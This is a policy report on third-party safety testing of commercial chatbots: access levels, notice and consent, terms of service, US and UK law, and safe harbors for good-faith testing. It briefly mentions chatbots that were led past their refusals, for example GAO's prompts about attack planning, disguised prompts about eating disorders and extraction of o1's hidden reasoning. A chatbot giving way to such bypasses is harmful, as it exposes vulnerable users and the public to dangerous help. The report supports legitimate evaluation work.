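# Notice, consent and access in third-party safety testing of commercial AI systems

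## Who tests commercial AI systems, and when the developer can be told or asked

In third-party safety testing, people outside an AI company examine its systems for harmful behavior and report what they find. The company that builds and offers the system is the developer, and the outside person or organization is the third-party evaluator. Many of the systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some evaluators test under an agreement with the developer, which often gives them more access than the public gets (agreed access). Others sign up as ordinary customers and test without an agreement (uninvited testing). Either way, the evaluator has to decide how much to tell the developer, when to tell it, and whether to ask permission for anything.

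A safety test differs from a test of skill. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of the propensity of a model (the trained program at the core of a chatbot) to cause or contribute to harm. The definition covers cases where a user openly asks for ways to hurt himself, and cases where a user asks in good faith about the dose of a drug and a wrong answer could do damage.

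Developers run safety tests on their own systems, and the usual argument for adding outside testers is that self-assessment invites bias. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Outside testing also has limits. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and judged the science too young to certify any system as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

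### Kinds of evaluator

Nonprofit laboratories do much of the technical work. One of them, Transluce, published a study in August 2026 of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. It used simulated users, which are programs that play the part of a person, and adjusted them to resemble real people talking to AI models. Axios reported the main finding under the headline *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). In November, Transluce announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would work inside OpenAI for six weeks as embedded evaluators. An organization that publishes research on chatbots may thus also depend on a chatbot's developer for access.

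Academics usually test public products. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a test of eight popular chatbots, in which very little prompting produced detailed answers on topics such as doses of illicit drugs. The researchers concluded that companies had failed to extend their protections around suicide and self-harm to nearly every other mental health condition.

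Among consumer and child-safety groups, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran one of the larger recent tests. It ran a set of prompts on teen ChatGPT accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched a teen mode for ChatGPT on August 18, the institute ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new mode failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the conversations warranted. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

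Journalists also run tests. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Government institutes tend to test by agreement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with work that led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. Other public bodies also examine chatbots. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, got four leading chatbots to supply information for hypothetical attacks after they initially refused, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help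 Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

Businesses also rate AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a commercial index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Constantin's *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Meta, itself a developer, had hundreds of contractors pose as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. A competitor and a charity may send the same prompts for different reasons, so a developer asked for consent has reason to care who is asking.

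### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends on its access to the system. With black-box access, it can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or reduced safeguards. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the internal calculations that turn a prompt into an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what testers gain and miss at each level.

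A black-box test can prove that a failure exists, since one transcript of a chatbot explaining a method of suicide is enough. It can also estimate how often the failure occurs on a given set of prompts. It cannot rule out failures on other prompts, because no sample covers everything a user might type, and the results vary with the tester's prompting technique. Testers also cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model declined or a separate filter, called a classifier, blocked the exchange.

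Uninvited evaluators have to wait until the product is released and test it with all its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues consider this unreliable for measuring what a dangerous user could do with a model, because the safeguards hide the full extent of the model's abilities and limits on the number of requests can keep the sample too small. The first objection applies much less to a consumer rating, since a parent wants to know how the product behaves with its safeguards on.

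Grey-box access lets the evaluator see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which give a more precise estimate of how likely an answer is than asking a question many times and counting the answers. The evaluator may also see how the filters responded to each prompt, and so distinguish the model's refusals from theirs. It may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, to learn whether the model retains harmful behavior that it does not normally show. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal states, and researchers have used such methods to uncover behavior that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate assessments, but also to carry the greatest risk of leaking trade secrets or the model's weights.

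Papers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse requests, as black-box, and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, documentation and training data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means access to a deployed system's records, such as its logs and standing instructions, but not to the model's internals. An evaluator that reports "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little unless it also lists what it could see and change.

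Evaluators need enough time as well as deep enough access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Uninvited evaluators can take as long as they like, but the public is already using the product while they test it.

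### An example: rating five chatbots on self-harm

Suppose a group wants to rate five chatbots on 1,000 prompts about self-harm. Some ask outright for a method, some come from a worried friend, and some only hint at despair. The group plans to publish a score for each chatbot so parents and schools can compare them.

A smaller study shows how such a test can work. Researchers from RAND, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote 30 questions about suicide and graded each by the risk it would signal from a real user. Asking which US state has the highest suicide rate counted as low risk, and asking how to make an attempt succeed counted as high risk. In October 2024 they put every question to three chatbots 100 times each and compared the answers with clinicians' judgment, as 404 Media reported. That produced 9,000 answers, while the group's test would yield 5,000 if it asked each question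 once and 500,000 if it asked each one 100 times. A developer's limits on requests could become an obstacle at the higher number.

Even with 1,000 prompts, a chatbot's score depends partly on chance. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets a 95 percent threshold for the harms it considers most severe. If a chatbot properly handles 95 percent of all such requests, and the prompts are a fair random sample of them, its score on 1,000 prompts will fall between about 93.6 and 96.4 percent in 19 tests out of 20, so a one-point gap between two chatbots would be little evidence of a real difference.

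The group must also decide what "properly" means. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots recognized distress well but frequently failed to refer users to help. A scoring rule that rewards recognition could therefore produce a different ranking from one that requires a referral. Developers would have views on which rule to use, and the group could ask for them before the test, after it, or not at all.

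### When the developer can be told or asked

The group might contact the five developers at five points. At each one, it can give them information, make a request, or do both.

| Moment | What the group can tell | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test, about its existence | That a self-harm rating is coming, and perhaps the month | Permission to run it |
| Before the test, about its content | The topics, the scoring rule or some practice items | Comments on whether the questions and scoring are fair |
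| While access is granted | Which accounts, versions and settings it is using | Higher request limits, internal information or reduced safeguards |
| Before publication | The scores and the failing transcripts | Corrections, a repair, or approval of the text |
| After publication | The full report and its method | A public reply, a plan for repair or a retest |

The first two rows are both forms of advance notice. A developer that knows only that a test is coming can prepare less than one that has practice items, which are sample questions the evaluator shares to help developers prepare. An evaluator that shares practice items can still keep its scored questions in a hidden test set.

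The fourth row also combines pre-publication notice with pre-publication review. With notice, the developer sees the findings early and the evaluator decides what to do with the developer's reply. Review gives the developer a contractual right to check, redact or approve the report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports on principles OpenAI published in September 2026, under which developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A right to request redactions is weaker than a right to approve the report, and much depends on who decides when the developer and evaluator disagree.

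Notice, consent and access are separate choices. The group could give notice without seeking consent by sending each developer its failing transcripts a week before publication, then publishing on the stated day whatever the reply. A developer could also consent to unannounced tests over the next year without being told when each one happens. If one of the five chatbots runs on a model whose weights are public, the group can download that model and examine its internals without telling or asking anyone, but it would not have access to the filters and instructions added in the finished product.

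When a model's weights are private, testers can get deeper access only if the developer knows about the test and agrees to it. That agreement doesn't settle whether the developer has any say over the report. The self-harm rating requires neither deeper access nor the developer's knowledge or agreement, because ordinary accounts are enough, although the terms of service that every user accepts may restrict what the group does with them.

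It can also be unclear whom to notify. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that a flaw in a model offered to other businesses affects every company that has built a product on it. He added that AI research had no settled rule about which of them to tell, or when. If two of the group's five chatbots run on the same company's model, a letter to the chatbots' makers might not reach the only people who can fix the flaw.

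### Four aims in conflict

The group wants an accurate score, one that matches what ordinary users get. Revealing the prompts could make the score less accurate, since a developer could tune its chatbot to them, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. But testers may also need to ask the developer questions to get an accurate score. OpenAI switched on its teen mode gradually, so the Youth AI Safety Institute had to confirm that its test accounts were in the new mode before it could compare results. A developer can answer that kind of question by email without seeing the prompts.

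Fairness to the developer requires at least a known standard and a chance to correct mistakes. In December 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT's teen accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the share of harmful responses rose to 82 percent after the researchers disguised risky prompts. A developer might object that few teenagers write that way, and an evaluator might answer that the determined ones do. Publishing both arguments beside the number helps readers. Fairness among the five developers is harder to achieve. If one offers the group grey-box access and the other four decline to, using that access in the scoring would make the ratings hard to compare.

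User safety can be a reason to publish findings quickly or to delay them. A published transcript that shows how to get around a refusal may reach someone in crisis, which is a reason to tell the developer first and wait for a fix. During that wait, however, parents continue to trust protections that may not work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and a family relying on those alerts would want to know at once. Practice items pose a similar problem. If they lead a developer to fix a real weakness, users benefit, but the later score is weaker evidence of how the chatbot would have behaved without the warning.

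Independence is the freedom to choose the questions and to publish an unwelcome answer. Deeper testing strains that independence because it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) observed, and a company can stop cooperating. Funding can also create pressure. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says that it keeps complete editorial independence. Its verdict on ChatGPT was about as harsh as a rating can be, which counts in its favor, though a single verdict cannot settle the matter. The group with its 1,000 prompts can protect its independence fairly easily by using public accounts and asking for nothing, but a laboratory that needs to inspect a developer's private weights does not have that option.

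## Terms of service and laws that restrict testing without permission

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract. The terms of service cover who may hold an account, when the company may close it and where disputes are heard. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product. Both apply to evaluators who test without permission, as they do to any other customer. Evaluators are also subject to laws on computer access, copyright and child abuse imagery. Breaking one of these laws can be a crime, while breaching the contract alone usually isn't.

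### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contains the most explicit ban on testing. The version that took effect on November 20 forbids customers from using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards", and defines neither phrase. Read literally, the first phrase covers every uninvited test of ChatGPT, including the Youth AI Safety Institute's 4,000 prompts on teen accounts. The policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in a passage about training rival models, so it may only confirm that benchmarking doesn't count as building a competitor. OpenAI's summary of its latest revision doesn't mention the safety-testing clause, which suggests that the clause predates that revision.

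Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from bypassing guardrails without prior authorization. It gives two examples: jailbreaking (wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material the model reads). The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

xAI, the maker of Grok, now trades as SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, bars the same two techniques and "adversarial prompting" as well. It exempts members of an "official Red Team", meaning a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and anyone with the company's written consent. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, asked only for its "official blessing", a phrase that left more room for argument.

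Google's general terms of May 2024 listed the same three techniques and exempted the company's own safety and bug testing programs. Its separate policy on generative AI, dated December 2024, let Google make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where the public benefit outweighed the harm. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five developers as they stood in November 2025. It found it harder to identify which terms applied for Google than for Anthropic, because several overlapping Google policies could apply to one product.

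| Developer | Documents | Bypassing safeguards | Automated use of consumer products | Route to permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy, November 2026; terms, January 2026 | Prohibits it, and "unsolicited safety testing" too | Prohibits automated extraction of data or answers | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Usage policy, November 2026; terms, October 2025 | Prohibits it without authorization | Prohibits it without explicit permission | Prior authorization |
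| Google | Terms, May 2024; AI policy, December 2024 | Prohibits it outside Google's own programs | Prohibits it where a site's instructions to bots do | Testing programs; exceptions at Google's discretion |
| Meta | General terms, January 2025; Llama 3.2 policy, September 2024 | Prohibits it for the Llama models | Prohibits automated data collection without permission | Prior permission |
| SpaceXSI | Usage policy, August 2026 | Prohibits it | Prohibits access by bots | Official red team or written consent |

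Meta's contract terms apply even to evaluators who never open an account. Anyone can download the Llama models, but the policy attached to Llama 3.2 prohibited users from intentionally circumventing its safety measures. Meta is far less likely to notice a breach, however, when the model runs on someone else's computer.

A tester can breach the terms by asking a plain question. Anthropic's ban on promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm gives "soliciting methods" as an example, and a researcher who asks Claude about methods is doing that, whatever Claude replies. OpenAI bars the "promotion or facilitation" of self-harm, so a tester could argue that a test does not promote it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can breach guardrails "despite its importance". They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum for work with ethical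 oversight, similar to the safe harbors that Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

Some terms of service restrict the automated access that large tests need. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, forbid customers to "automatically or programmatically extract" data or answers, or to get around limits on the number of requests. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access by bot or script except through an API key or with explicit permission. An API lets a customer's software send prompts directly to a model, and developers sell access to it for this kind of automated use. But a model reached through an API usually lacks the chatbot's instructions, filters and parental controls, so a large test run that way may measure something other than what the public uses.

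Creating a test account can itself break a company's terms. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration, so an adult who signs up as a fifteen-year-old violates its terms. Anthropic's policy prohibits opening several accounts to avoid detection or to send similar prompts that break its rules.

Bans on competitive use can affect what a charity does with its test results, even if it has no model to sell. OpenAI's November policy bans supplying its models' answers as training material for a competing model, including answers first collected in an evaluation. The ban also covers labels and scores if someone uses them in training. An evaluator could therefore break the rule by sending its graded ChatGPT transcripts to another developer to help train a safer chatbot.

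In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms of service. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, partly on prompts about self-harm and child abuse material. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, which it called standard practice. Companies of that size can settle the matter between themselves, but the published terms give small nonprofits no equivalent assurance.

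### From warning to lawsuit

Enforcement normally starts with the account. Anthropic says that if it suspects a breach, it may warthe user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. ConductAtlas notes that the November revision added the warning. Anthropic also tells users that triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules, which helps testers whose prompts often trigger blocks.

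The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, lets the company close an account without notice and at its sole discretion. The enterprise version (2026) gives business customers at least two business days to fix a breach before suspension, except in cases such as urgent security risks and repeated serious violations. Both OpenAI and SpaceXSI let users appeal suspensions. Outsiders have had little means of checking how fairly companies apply these rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

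OpenAI has warned people who test AI for a living. In September 2024, soon after releasing o1, a model that worked through problems in a hidden chain of reasoning, the company emailed users who had tried to make the model reveal that reasoning and threatened them with loss of access. Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug bounty program at Mozilla, said he received one of the emails after a series of jailbreaks. OpenAI's current policy expressly bans extracting "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards.

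Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that short prompts could make Midjourney's image generator produce near copies of frames from well-known films. After he published examples, Midjourney banned him without refunding his subscription. He opened a new account, published more results, and lost that account too. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the episode in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. By then, Midjourney had changed its terms to threaten users who tried to violate copyright with a permanent ban or legal action. The rule makes sense against someone who sells copied images, but it penalized Southen for showing that the product could copy them, which he could only do by prompting it.

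In an older precedent from social media, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy in August 2021. The two New York University researchers studied political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited user privacy and its obligations under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An FTC official replied publicly that the order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

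A developer can also raise a breach of its terms when defending itself in a lawsuit, without suing the tester. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright and filed examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. Evaluators can expect the same argument whenever their transcripts become evidence.

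The contracts also determine how much a tester could owe. Anthropic's consumer terms require customers to cover the company's losses and legal fees from a breach. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business and API customers excluded claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, except against customers who broke the usage restrictions. Those customers' liability was still capped at one year's fees unless they had acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. A court might well consider deliberately bypassing a safeguard to be willful misconduct.

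### US law on access to computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American statute on hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that a person who broke a website's terms had exceeded authorized access. Under that reading, a company could make a use of its website a crime by prohibiting it in the terms.

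Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, challenged that view in Sandvig v. Barr. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms banned false accounts. In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Act. He wrote that the opposite reading risked turning each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". The planned research closely resembles a chatbot test with invented teenagers. However, a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

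The Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States in June 2021. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database in return for money, which police rules forbade. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the Act covers people who reach files or databases that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer system.

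Under Van Buren, an evaluator who sends prompts through an ordinary account has authorized access, because the developer has invited the public to send them. Breaking into another user's conversations would be unauthorized. The Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can limit access or only technical barriers can. A developer could therefore still argue that a clause against safety testing puts the whole service off limits to testers, though the argument looks weak because it would revive the theory that Van Buren rejected.

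Continuing to test after a ban is riskier. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking terms of use was not enough for liability under the Act. But it still found against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its internet address. Someone in Southen's position, who opens a new account after a ban, is closer to Power Ventures than to Wilson and Mislove.

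In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote security or safety. The department also said that breaching terms of service does not by itself justify charges, and its examples included creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites. It is doubtful that a chatbot that encourages a starving teenager has a "security flaw", so a safety evaluator may get more protection from the statement on terms of service than from the one on security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or private companies, and a later administration could withdraw it.

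### The refusal of a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for a lawful purpose. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption for good-faith security research was written for flaws in software security and did not clearly extend to testing for bias or harmful answers.

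In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption covering research on generative AI. They argued that account bans, limits on requests and other controls deterred researchers who feared liability under section 1201. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in support of protecting such research. The Register advised against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024.

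The petition failed because it did not show that section 1201 itself hinders a lawful use, which an exemption requires. The Register concluded that the obstacles the petitioners described came from the companies' control over their own platforms. Companies can suspend accounts without relying on copyright law, so an exemption would not have restored suspended accounts. She recognized the importance of the research and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

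That reasoning is mildly reassuring for an evaluator who only types prompts, because it implies that the obstacle is contracts rather than copyright. But an evaluator who bypasses an actual access control, for example to reach a hidden model, still has no AI exemption to rely on. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Suing the critic

Contract law lets a company sue over a report without having to prove the report false. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in California in July 2023. The Centre, which later tested ChatGPT's teen accounts, had collected posts from the network with an automated tool, against the terms of service, and had used another organization's login to an analytics service to view more data. It then reported that hate speech was flourishing on the network. X Corp.'s claims included breach of contract and violation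 of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The outcome depended on X's choice to seek damages for lost advertising revenue. Advertisers had left because of what the report said, not because posts had been collected. A company that wants compensation for the effects of speech must normally sue for defamation and prove that the speaker got the facts wrong, which X had not tried to do. The judge also struck out the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets courts dismiss suits aimed at public debate at an early stage and make the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

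The ruling protects evaluators less than it may seem to. A company would have a stronger contract claim if it could show that testing had directly harmed it, for example by straining its servers. It could also set damages in its terms beforehand. X's terms of November 2024, for example, set damages of $15,000 for every million posts viewed in a day beyond the permitted number. The group also had to pay for its defense before it won.

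The choice of court matters as well. In Texas, X brought a similar case against Media Matters, which had reported seeing major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X accused the group of setting up an unrepresentative account and refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. It sued for business disparagement and interference with its contracts, and Judge Reed O'Connor allowed the case to proceed in August 2024. A developer could make the same accusation against any evaluator that disguises its prompts or repeats them until one produces a failure. Under SpaceXSI's terms for consumers who use Grok directly, disputes normally go to a court in one of two Texas counties. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration but keeps the right to ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

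### Contracts that forbid publication

Some contracts restrict benchmarking or the publication of its results. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, forbid customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information". An earlier business version of xAI's *Terms of Service* barred customers from using tools to "benchmark any Services". Lawyers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle then added a ban on publishing benchmarks to its license.

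Broadly worded terms could also restrict testers. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms", which a damning safety rating would cause. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement barred each side from using the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. The clause is headed "No Publicity" and looks aimed at marketing, but read literally, it also prevented an API customer from publishing a table of scores with OpenAI's name in it without that permission.

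In People v. Network Associates (2003), a New York court ordered a software company to stop using language that restricted what customers could publish about its products. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers that they could not publish product reviews without its prior consent or disclose benchmark results without its approval. New York's attorney general sued after the company used the clause to demand that a magazine retract an unfavorable review of its firewall. The court ruled against the company mainly because the notice was deceptive. It referred to "rules and regulations", so customers might think that the government backed the ban, and a clearly worded clause might have survived.

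The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a standard-form contract that bars an individual customer from publishing a review or "performance assessment", or penalizes the customer for doing so. It applies only if the customer had no real chance to negotiate, which is true of anyone who signs up for a chatbot. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act. Reviewers can't sue under it, but a company that sues a reviewer can't rely on a void term. Companies keep their rights over defamation and trade secrets.

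The Act only partly protects evaluators. It covers individuals, so an organization that signs a business contract, such as the one containing Cognition's ban, may fall outside it. The Act also protects the review but not how the reviewer gathered the material. A developer cannot use a standard consumer contract to stop a parent from posting an alarming conversation, but it can still close the parent's account for jailbreaking.

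Ownership of transcripts causes relatively little trouble. OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in the answers they receive, which helps evaluators who want to quote them at length. Anthropic does the same, "subject to your compliance" with its terms. A tester who has broken those terms might therefore not own the answers, but would still have a strong fair use claim for quoting them in a critical report.

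### The United Kingdom

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it contains no defence for research or the public interest. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent from whoever controls it. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords decided that permission to see some accounts was not permission to see others of the same kind. An evaluator who opens a public chatbot has consent to use it, but the Act does not settle whether the terms of service can withdraw that consent for testing. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

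Testing whether an AI model can produce sexual images of children can itself be a crime. British law makes it an offence to create or possess such an image, including an artificial one, so a tester who gets a model to produce one has broken the law. This left developers and charities largely unable to test for the problem before a model's release, and they had to wait for offenders' images to turn up online.

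In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for child sexual abuse imagery under strict conditions. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The foundation said its reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025.

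The state grants this permission, which removes the threat of prosecution but does not by itself change the terms of service. A charity testing a commercial product would therefore still want the developer's agreement. Without that agreement, the charity may be reported, since Anthropic tells the authorities when it detects such material and SpaceXSI sends suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

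### The self-harm rating under these rules

Suppose the group works in the United States and is rating five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. Its 1,000 prompts carry different contractual risks. The products are meant to answer a question from a worried friend, but an outright request for a method falls within Anthropic's clause on soliciting methods. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, so on a literal reading the group would need OpenAI's agreement to test ChatGPT with even the friend's question. The Anthropic and SpaceXSI policies contain no comparable blanket ban.

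At two minutes per question, one person could put every prompt to all five chatbots once by hand in about four working weeks, which would avoid the bans on bots. Asking everything 100 times would take that person around eight years, so the larger design needs software. The group could use the developers' APIs, though it would then be testing slightly different products, or run scripts on consumer accounts and risk losing them partway through. For a rating meant for parents, the smaller test on the real products is probably better. The group should also record which version of Grok it used, because SpaceXSI leaves Grok on the social network X to X's own terms. CryptoRank's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission to use* reports that those terms treat bypassing controls through "prompt engineering" as misuse.

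Criminal charges are unlikely as long as the group uses its own accounts and doesn't access other people's data. If a developer suspends the group's account, the group should appeal or stop, and publish the results it has, noting what it couldn't test. Opening a replacement account would breach Anthropic's policy, and could turn a contract dispute into a computer-access claim if the developer had explicitly told the group to stay away.

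A lawsuit over the published scores would be hard to win in California, where X lost, and somewhat less predictable in Texas. The group can improve its position by keeping complete transcripts, reporting how many attempts each failure took, and leaving out prompts that could produce sexual material about minors. It should also save everything outside the accounts before contacting any developer, since a company that learns of the test can close the accounts the same day.

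## Safe harbors for good-faith testing

A safe harbor protects people from a penalty as long as they meet stated conditions. Software companies have long offered one to outsiders who look for security flaws in their products. Under the main proposal for AI testing, developers would promise not to sue good-faith testers (the legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts (the technical safe harbor).

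Testers are still exposed if a company promises only not to sue them or only to keep their accounts open. Midjourney stopped Reid Southen's testing by closing his accounts, and a promise not to sue would not have reopened them. X Corp. sued the Centre for Countering Digital Hate over a report that had already been published, so guaranteed account access would not have protected the Centre from the lawsuit.

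### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asks developers to make both promises and includes draft wording for each. Southen was one of its 23 authors, most of whom worked at American universities.

In the legal part, the developer waives any terms of service that forbid the research, agrees to treat the testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and agrees not to bring copyright claims over bypassed technical locks. If someone else sues the tester, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith. In the technical part, the developer makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the account, offers a transparent appeal against suspensions, and reinstates researchers it wrongly penalized. It also agrees not to limit research merely because the results may hurt the company.

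In return, testers test only the systems the developer has opened to them, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. The protected research includes any behavior the usage policy bans, so the group planning the self-harm rating could ask a chatbot outright for a method.

A company can waive only its own claims, so a prosecutor could still charge a tester who got a model to produce an illegal image. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments add their own protection, by statute or by a policy statement.

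The authors also reviewed the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024. None of the seven fully protected safety research.

| Developer | Safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking a user's prompt | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
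| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but permits stress testing if testers report harmful answers | No | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbor in January 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the authors found the new scope ambiguous. They emailed the company to ask how its usage policy treated research and got no reply. Meta and Anthropic each kept sole discretion over whether a tester had acted in good faith. A promise on those terms gives testers little protection in a dispute, because the company that wants to punish the tester also decides whether the promise applies.

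Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check the cases. They also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

Their evidence that the rules deter research comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, who described pressure to choose milder subjects, such as text rather than images, and to share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They admit that these conversations left out people who had decided against such research altogether. Those are the people most affected, so the conversations can't show how much testing the rules prevented.

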